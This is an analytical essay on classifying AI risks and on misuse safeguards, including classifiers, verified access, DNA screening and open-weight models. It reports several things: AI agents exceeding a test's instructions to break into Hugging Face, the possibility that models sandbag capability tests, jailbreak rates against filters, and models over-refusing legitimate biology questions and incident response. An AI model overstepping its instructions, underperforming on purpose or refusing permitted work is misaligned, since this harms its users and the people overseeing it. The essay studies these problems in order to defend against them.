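A company can drop a danger from its policy if it has set no threshold for it, even when the danger is as large as before. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it added sabotage by AI systems, split chemical and biological weapons into novel and existing ones, and removed radiological and nuclear weapons. It also removed its references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. Williams and Freund report that the company gave no explanation, and suggest that it may have come to think these risks unlikely to be catastrophic. Anthropic does test and restrict its models' cyber abilities, but under other rules. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* describes this as hard to justify after Claude Mythos Preview.

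OpenAI and Google DeepMind have changed their treatment of persuasion in opposite ways. In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It removed persuasion in April 2025, saying that it would handle the risk in other ways, such as restrictions on political campaigning. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, covering models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

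Anthropic had considered persuasion too, but said in its 2025 policy that the ability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that this approach to risk management is backwards, because poor understanding is a reason to assume a wider range of possible harm. In the same policy, Anthropic had also promised a compelling case that it had not overlooked any substantial threat. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence would probably be disastrous, but their criticism doesn't depend on that view.

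Collman and colleagues also point out that listing risks separately does not estimate the total risk. As an invented example, suppose a company accepts any danger with less than a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and finds five independent dangers at 0.9% each. It would accept all five, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 4.4% a year, not counting any dangers the company missed.

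The schemes place the same four dangers quite differently:

| Scheme | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyber attacks | Manipulation | AI acting against its developers' wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Malicious use | Malicious use | Malicious use | Malfunction |
| EU code of practice | Separate risk | Separate risk | Separate risk | Separate risk |
| SB 53 | Expert-level assistance | Attacks without meaningful oversight | Not named | Evading control, and some crimes |
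| Anthropic, July 2026 | Two thresholds | Outside the policy | Outside the policy | Sabotage by misaligned systems |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tracked | Tracked | Dropped | Separate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Misuse | Misuse | Misuse | Misalignment |

### How the division shapes the work

Misuse and loss of control call for different evidence. For misuse, a developer can assume that somebody will want to do harm, so it mainly needs to find out how the model could help them. Harm from misalignment requires a model that is both able and disposed to cause it. Anthropic therefore uses biology tests and trials with people to judge the danger from weapons, and relies heavily on studies of the model's behaviour to judge the danger from misalignment. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5's alignment risk as very low partly because the model showed no new worrying tendencies, but that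 finding does not reduce the risk of a terrorist using the model.

The remedies for misuse and misalignment also differ. Developers counter misuse by restricting what customers can get from a model and protecting the model from theft. To guard against misalignment, Anthropic proposes limiting what AI systems can access inside the company, reviewing their code and monitoring what they do.

Different specialists work on misuse and loss of control. In 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that people concerned with misuse looked for lessons from fields such as biotechnology, while people concerned with accidents turned to machine-learning scientists and engineers. Anthropic's published safety goals still have separate headings for safeguards and alignment. This specialisation is sensible, since a virologist may know little about detecting deception in a language model.

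But evidence about the two risks is harder to separate than the teams that work on them. Collman and colleagues warn that a highly capable model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A biology test meant to measure misuse risk would then understate that risk because the model was misaligned.

Anthropic's own thresholds also cover both misuse and loss of control. Its threshold for misaligned systems includes sabotage that an AI system could carry out if directed to do so "either deliberately or inadvertently", so the intent could come from a malicious employee. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that a developer argue that outside users cannot exploit the model for catastrophic harm, that insiders, including the chief executive, cannot do so either, and that the model has no dangerous goals of its own. Google DeepMind similarly treats AI research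 ability as a source of both misuse and misalignment, so both companies have partly given up the division at the highest levels of ability.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

If risks are classified by intent, the break-in counts as loss of control, or at least an accident, because OpenAI's staff intended only to run a test.

This classification depends on how strictly one defines control. The International AI Safety Report describes loss of control as having no clear path to regaining it, but OpenAI could have ended the attack by shutting down its own test. The EU code refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model, which fits better because the agents did not reliably follow directions. Under SB 53, the agents' conduct matches the clause on unsupervised cyber attacks and arguably the one on evading control, but the law counts an incident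 as a catastrophe only if it is far more destructive than this one.

There is also a case for grouping the break-in with misuse. The agents succeeded because they were good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which is the ability that misuse evaluations measure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition of misuse requires only unethical use, so someone who thinks OpenAI ran the test recklessly could call it misuse without accusing anyone of malice. And Hugging Face would have had to replace the same passwords and fix the same flaws if a criminal had used the same agents to attack it.

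The case for loss of control is stronger, because OpenAI needed different remedies from the ones that stop criminals. Banning the customer or refusing the request would not have helped, since OpenAI was the customer and had made the request deliberately. It needed better isolation, monitoring of its own agents, and staff who would stop a test after a warning. For Hugging Face, the classification made little practical difference.

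The break-in also shows a problem with treating the two dangers separately. OpenAI removed its misuse filters to measure accurately what an attacker could do with the models. This seemed safe with respect to misuse, because the test had no malicious user. But the filters might also have restrained agents that exceeded their instructions, so removing them made an unintended attack more likely. A company that assessed both dangers before each test would be more likely to notice this.

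### Describing a risk in more than one way

Other schemes describe an incident along several dimensions instead of assigning it to a single category. Chin's 2025 paper, which classed weapons risks as intentional and human, uses seven dimensions in all, including how competent the actor is, how far the harm reaches and whether it follows directly from the cause. Such a scheme could describe the Hugging Face break-in as an attack that AI systems carried out, that nobody intended and that people's mistakes allowed.

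Seven dimensions with only two values each allow 128 combinations, and no company could maintain separate tests and safeguards for each. This much detail is therefore more useful for investigating an incident than for deciding in advance who should prepare for it.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), whose contributors include people from Chinese technology companies and foreign research institutes, sorts risks by their effects into five areas: crime and misuse, the reliability of information, critical systems, society and people's thinking, and catastrophe. It then sets priorities by urgency and consequence. It recommends promptly containing harm that is frequent and spreads fast, and monitoring harm that builds up slowly so that adjustments can be made early. Where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that developers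 test for dangerous abilities before release and keep the means to shut a system down.

This approach helps in the first days after an attack, because a response based on urgency can begin before anyone knows the intent. Hugging Face, for example, had to contain the break-in before anyone knew who or what was behind it. But the five areas also overlap. The World Internet Conference includes the spread of dangerous capabilities under catastrophe, so a chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both catastrophe and misuse. The report also excludes military uses of AI, which include much of what Khlaaf and colleagues consider most neglected.

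The best defence of the rough division is that it helps assign responsibility. The police should look for anyone who intended the harm, and if nobody did, attention turns to the developer or operator whose system caused it. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says that calling something an accident can assign blame, noting that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. To him, "structural" suggests instead that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

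That is a danger in calling the Hugging Face incident structural. Competitive pressure may have contributed to the break-in, as it did to the Uber crash, but OpenAI had a warning two weeks beforehand and could have stopped the test. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's comparison, a different decision by one company would probably have prevented the harm.

The division is misleading when people assume that only one party can be responsible. A criminal who extorts money with an AI agent is guilty of extortion, but the developer may also be responsible if it ignored signs that its safeguards were failing. In the same discussion, another commenter places unintended harm from negligence between accident and misuse. In such cases, investigators can ask separately who wanted the harm, whether the AI system exceeded its instructions and who could have prevented the harm. In the Hugging Face case, nobody wanted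 the harm, the system exceeded its instructions, and OpenAI could have prevented it.

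## How the argument steered safeguards towards refusals, access controls and customer screening

Developers have to choose their safeguards before they know who will want to cause harm, and most have planned for a customer who wants help with an attack. The usual safeguards follow from that assumption. A person who lacks a skill has to ask the model for help, so the model can refuse or a filter can block the answer. Asking requires an account, which the developer can monitor and close. Few people have a good reason to request the most dangerous kinds of help, so the developer can verify the identity of those who do and give them access. Anyone building a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA, so the companies that sell DNA can screen both the order and the buyer.

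For models that can help with existing weapons, Anthropic's policy recommends that developers make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Both routes involve a person trying to use or steal the model, so the safeguards closely follow the argument.

### Refusals and filters

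Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but a model has to judge a request largely by what the user tells it. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025, for example, presented their break-ins as security testing.

A classifier is a separate program that sorts text into categories, here permitted and forbidden. Someone who talks the model into answering still has to get the answer past the classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's version. Researchers write a "constitution", a set of rules about which content is allowed, and use it to generate many artificial examples. The classifiers learn from these examples and from a large pool of harmless text. One classifier checks the request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it. If a new danger appears, the researchers can change the rules and retrain the classifiers.

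Anthropic has used classifiers of this kind since May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 protections. These also include exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. The company promises to keep its filters at least as robust as the initial ones, which is a modest promise because people have since found ways past that design.

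In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attributed some of the failures to a classifier that checked the answer without the request. An answer can look harmless by itself but be harmful as a reply to a particular request. They replaced the classifier that checked only requests with one that checks the request and the answer together.

This took more compute, so they added a first check that reads the model's internal activity. That check needs very little extra compute because the model produces the activity anyway. Only suspicious conversations go on to a second check, which uses more compute. The first check can therefore raise many false alarms without annoying anyone, since a false alarm leads only to a closer look.

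To test the designs, Cunningham and colleagues offered rewards to people who could get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants found 13 serious failures in about 695,000 queries to the older design, and two in about 226,000 queries to the design that reads both sides of the conversation. The second design's failure rate was about half the first's, but it is based on only two failures. If the designs were equally strong, chance would produce a difference at least this favourable about a quarter of the time.

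The evidence for the final system is better. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a method that got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. However, expert testers outside the reward scheme had used automated tools and substantial effort to find such methods for an intermediate version. An attacker with similar skills and more time might find one for the final system.

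Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful. Two methods that worked on the older design cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. A filter can therefore reduce uplift even when it fails to block an answer, although Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that weaken the model less.

They also ran the final system on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first version. Even at the lower rate, most of the people a filter stops are probably harmless, because attackers are so rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that a service handles 100 million exchanges, 100 of them from attackers, and the filter catches 95 of those. At a rate of 0.05%, it flags 50,000 exchanges, so it stops more than 500 harmless ones for every dangerous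 one.

### Turning test results into an estimate of risk

The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes a way for developers to use safeguard tests when deciding whether to release a model. Testers estimate how much effort an attacker would need to get around the safeguards, such as 100 hours to beat a filter. That figure alone doesn't tell the developer whether to release the model, so the developer puts it into an "uplift model", which calculates how many people the extra effort would deter.

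*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which the institute wrote with Redwood Research and others, sets out the calculation:

1. Estimate the risk if the assistant is not released, from the time an attack would take and the number of novices willing to spend that long.
2. Estimate the risk if it is released without safeguards, then use the test results to work out how far the safeguards lower it.
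3. Subtract the first estimate from the second. The difference is the risk that the release adds.

For example, suppose the number of people willing to see a project through is 4,000 divided by the hours it takes. A project of 2,000 hours then attracts two people, and one of 500 hours attracts eight. The other figures in this table are also invented, except for two. Participants reported taking an average of 27 hours to find a method that got all eight questions answered under Anthropic's older design, and the only such method found when one classifier checked both sides took 100 hours.

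| | Total hours | People who persist | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 2,000 | 2 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 500 | 8 | 6 |
| Safeguards that take 27 hours to beat | 527 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| Safeguards that take 100 hours to beat | 600 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| Safeguards that take 1,500 hours to beat | 2,000 | 2 | 0 |

In this example, a filter that takes 100 hours to bypass removes less than a quarter of the added risk. Someone prepared to spend months on a weapon would probably spend another two or three weeks bypassing it.

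The example understates the protection filters give in some ways. Novices would take longer than people who break filters for rewards, and an attacker whose account is closed may have to start again. But it also overstates that protection, because only one person has to find a method. If that person publishes it, everyone else needs minutes instead of weeks.

The institute therefore wants developers to keep measuring the risk after release, for instance by continuing to pay people who find new methods. If the estimate rises too far, it wants them to improve the safeguards or change the release. As in Righetti's estimates, the weakest input is how many people would try, but a developer doing the calculation must at least state that number rather than assume that a filter is sufficient because it is hard to beat.

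### Watching accounts and checking users

Besides running classifiers on single conversations, developers can review what an account does over weeks, which is how Anthropic found its five biology cases. Closing an account is less effective than finding it because the customer can return, as the operator of the covert service for life scientists did within days.

Anthropic concluded that state-linked researchers "routinely evade our access controls" (quoted in Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). The company argues that safe access to such material will require evidence about the account and the institution behind it, and that developers must keep enough data to notice misuse.

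That reasoning led to verified access, in which users show who they are and where they work, and the developer then relaxes the filters for them. In 2026, developers used it in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers, and OpenAI limited who could use GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. If verified access works, developers can apply strict filters to everyone else without stopping vaccine research or security testing.

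The checks work best against the novice in the standard uplift argument, who has no laboratory or employer to name, and less well against the people Anthropic found, most of whom were working scientists at real institutions. A credential check can establish that someone is a virologist, but not what their research is for. Criminals can also steal or borrow a verified account.

Verification also makes access harder for honest users. A university laboratory can prove its legitimacy more easily than a new company, an independent security researcher or a scientist in a country the developer knows little about. These users either do without the best tools or get around the rules, and getting around the rules makes them harder to distinguish from attackers.

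### The limited release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic went further and released a model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders. Through Project Glasswing, they could look for flaws before attackers had anything similar. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

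The head start lasted about five months. By September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that had a similar ability to build complete attacks. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on.

The 10,000 flaws had been discovered but not necessarily repaired, and the head start helped some defenders more than others. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and often lack the staff to use such help.

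### Screening DNA orders

The safeguards described so far all depend on the developer. DNA screening would still work if they all failed, because a person with a complete plan from an AI system still needs the material. A seller compares the ordered sequence with known sequences from dangerous organisms and checks that the buyer has a legitimate use for it. If either check raises a concern, a specialist can review the order before the seller ships it.

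This approach has two main gaps. A buyer can look for a seller that doesn't screen, so voluntary screening by most companies protects much less than universal screening would. Better design tools could also make comparing sequences less effective. Bettelheim and Owens report a warning from researchers at six American and British universities that current AI models can create sequences that evade screening software. Checks on the buyer would still work, so sellers have good reason to screen both buyers and sequences.

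The American rules on screening have been unsettled since 2025. President Biden's order on AI led to a 2024 federal framework that told scientists with federal funding to buy only from sellers that screened. It did not cover buyers without federal funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. Bettelheim and Owens still described the oversight of high-risk research as a patchwork in September 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan include better screening of orders among the measures they want governments to take.

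Customer screening is the least settled of these safeguards, which is odd because the case for it doesn't depend on whether AI provides any uplift. Sceptics argue that obtaining materials is the main barrier to a biological attack, and screening protects that barrier. If they are wrong and more people now have the necessary skill, the barrier matters even more.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

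On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Some launches had already been delayed as a result. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reported the pause.

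The release pause is separate from the training delay that Amodei announced the same day. Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The release pause affects who can use what the company has already built, and it has no fixed end.

The pause is the clearest case yet of a filter determining when a company can sell a model. In January, Cunningham and colleagues had described their system as ready for production, but ten months later the company judged its classifiers inadequate for the models it wanted to release. Both judgments can be right, because a more capable model gives more help to anyone who gets past the filter, so the same filter leaves more risk. The classifiers may also need to cover more subjects than the weapons questions in the January test.

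Outsiders can't tell how far the filters fell short of the standard, because Amodei gave no measure of it. An uplift model like the one the AI Security Institute proposes would make such a decision easier to check. If Anthropic published its estimate of the risk with the current filters and the level of risk it would accept, others could at least argue about the inputs.

### What legitimate users lose

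The most obvious complaint about refusals comes from biologists, whose legitimate questions some models refuse. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) asked four models a set of legitimate biology questions. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 32.0%, while Google's Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none.

A refusal rate of one in three is consistent with the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured, because the first is a share of questions like Mahato's and the second is a share of all traffic. Very little of what people ask a chatbot is about biology that could be dangerous. If one exchange in a thousand were a question like Mahato's, refusing a third of them would affect only about 0.03% of all traffic. A company that looks at its total traffic can therefore conclude that its safeguards hardly bother anyone, while a microbiologist finds the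 product close to unusable.

In another test, Mahato used sets of questions on the same topic with different levels of risk. A Claude Opus model refused the riskier versions 55 percentage points more often than the harmless ones. Adding another filter on top of the model's own refusals didn't widen this gap. Of the two combinations that met the study's standard, one narrowed it by 4.3 points and the other left it unchanged. Developers who add layers of filters may be adding to their costs without gaining much protection.

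The models that refused none of these questions did not hinder legitimate biologists asking them, but a low refusal rate is an achievement only if the model also stops attackers. Mahato cautions that none of the measurements show a reduction in biological risk.

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's security staff wanted to use AI models to work out from its records what had happened. They first tried commercial models, which blocked their requests because they contained large numbers of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

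Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) noted that this part of the announcement drew even more attention than the break-in. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) also reported the refusals. The safeguards restrained only the victim, because OpenAI had switched off the filters for the agents that carried out the attack.

Verified access could have prevented this if Hugging Face had arranged it in advance. A company under attack can't wait several days for a developer to check its credentials. Large security firms will probably have access already, but a hospital or a small business may not learn that it needs access until an emergency. A quick way to get temporary access would help these organizations more than a list of approved customers.

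### Should defences be outside the model?

Hugging Face's experience fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that whether a capability is harmful depends on its context, which a model often lacks. Their example is an attacker who uses AI to find employees' details online and write each of them a persuasive email. No single task is malicious. Only the attacker's own software combines the tasks into a fraud, and the model that writes the email has no information about whether it is for marketing or phishing.

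They conclude that model-level controls will either block too many legitimate users or fail to stop attackers who split a harmful project into harmless parts. Their earlier article *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, distinguishes this problem from that of people tricking a model into breaking its rules. Developers might one day prevent such tricks, but an attacker who only asks for a persuasive email doesn't need them.

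They propose strengthening defences at the places where attacks arrive. For phishing, these include email scanning, browsers that block malicious websites, and staff training. For biology, they favour order screening and controls on buying materials. They don't want developers to abandon refusals, which they think can slow casual attackers.

Their argument is convincing for phishing and much of cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need the same help, but less so for the most dangerous parts of biology. Millions of people have a good reason to want a persuasive email, but very few need detailed help making a pandemic virus more transmissible, and a developer can check those few individually. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, which is sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor, acknowledges the argument that some outputs are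 harmful in themselves and that the model is the most efficient place to stop them.

Developers can also supply some of the missing context. They can have filters read a whole exchange instead of a single message, and they can verify users before granting access to learn more about who is asking. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a model able to judge its users' intentions well would need extensive access to their personal information, which attackers could then try to steal through the model. But a developer can check a laboratory's credentials once, outside the model, without giving the model access to anyone's private messages.

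The greater difficulty with relying on outside defences is that, as Kapoor and Narayanan admit, the American government's record of strengthening them is underwhelming, because the work requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies. A developer can install a filter without any of these. Until governments strengthen outside defences as Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, a model's weak safeguards may be the only ones a particular attacker meets.

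### Models that anyone can download

Most of these controls don't work on open-weight models. Someone who runs a model on their own computer has no account for the developer to close and no reason to install the developer's classifier. They can also remove the model's tendency to refuse. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed.

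That figure is a poor measure of danger, since it includes models of every size and people remove safeguards for many reasons. But GLM-5.3 is capable and easy to alter. In Anthropic's tests, it wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and after researchers removed its restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that refusals stop 80% of would-be biological attackers, classifiers stop 90% of the rest, account monitoring stops half of those who remain, and DNA screening stops 70% of the last group. If the safeguards work independently, only 0.3% of attackers would get past all four. The first three depend on the model's developer, so attackers could avoid them all by switching to an open-weight model. DNA screening alone would then let 30% through, a hundred times as many.

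People who download a model can't simply switch off the filtering of its training data, as they can with other developer safeguards. Filtering is most promising for specialised biological knowledge and much less promising for cyber skills, which are hard to separate from programming.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue more broadly that restricting access can delay attackers by a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They argue that governments would have to control what researchers publish and which models companies release to make the restrictions last. They accept that a short delay can give defenders time to prepare, so their disagreement with Anthropic over the release of Mythos Preview is smaller than it looks and concerns what to do after the delay.

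Some researchers also doubt that open-weight models have done much damage so far. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports an argument by Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models. He argues that the case for banning such models is weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. This is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used.

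Controls on closed models still have some value while those models are better or more convenient than open ones. The criminals and spies in Anthropic's reports used Claude despite its safeguards, presumably because it was worth the trouble. Websites that distribute models can also make altered versions harder to find. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to systems, and in early October it took down one advertised for offensive cyber attacks, though Stokel-Walker found similar models still available. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing such models to everyone is a different matter.

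### When no customer intends harm

All of these arguments depend on somebody wanting to attack. Nobody wanted to in the Hugging Face break-in, and some safeguards would do nothing in such a case however well they worked. The table covers the case of an agent that goes beyond a legitimate customer's instructions.

| Safeguard | What it examines | Could it stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The request and the user's explanation | Only if the model also refuses harmful steps that it thought of itself |
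| Classifier | The text going into and out of the model | Yes, if it covers that kind of harm and the operator has left it on |
| Account monitoring | Activity over time | Yes, if someone responds quickly enough |
| Verified access | The customer's identity | No, because the customer is legitimate |
| DNA screening | The sequence and the buyer | The sequence check could, but the buyer would pass |
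| Repairing flaws and limiting what agents can reach | The systems themselves | Yes, whoever or whatever attacks |

When an agent does harm without a malicious customer, safeguards that examine the action can still work, but those that examine a person's identity or purpose can't. A classifier can block working attacks on software whether a criminal requested the attack or an agent decided on it. But an agent can also do harm with steps that look ordinary, such as logging in with a password it has found, and filters then have the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor described.

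Verified access could even increase this danger. It gives trusted customers a model with fewer restrictions, so there are fewer filters to stop an agent that exceeds its instructions while working for one of them. OpenAI's cyber test was an extreme example, because no customer could be more trusted than the developer itself. A company that grants an exemption should therefore require more isolation and monitoring, even when it fully trusts the customer's honesty.

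Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences outside the model also protect against AI systems that act against their users' wishes. The break-in partly supports this argument. Ordinary security practice would have removed the exposed passwords and keys that the agents used, but even a careful company has much less protection against unknown flaws.

According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, preventing misuse depends on a developer's safeguards, while preventing loss of control depends on training a model carefully, being able to examine it and being willing to hold it back. If a developer pauses general release until its misuse classifiers improve, it addresses only misuse, because the model can still act inside the company.

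Anthropic has taken separate steps for its internal use of AI. According to Johnson, it delayed full internal use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls, and it has given outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. Its policy also includes a plan to keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff and models. Such a search doesn't depend on anyone's intent, but it covers only Anthropic's own work. A customer who runs hundreds of agents would need something similar, and few safeguards against malicious customers provide it.
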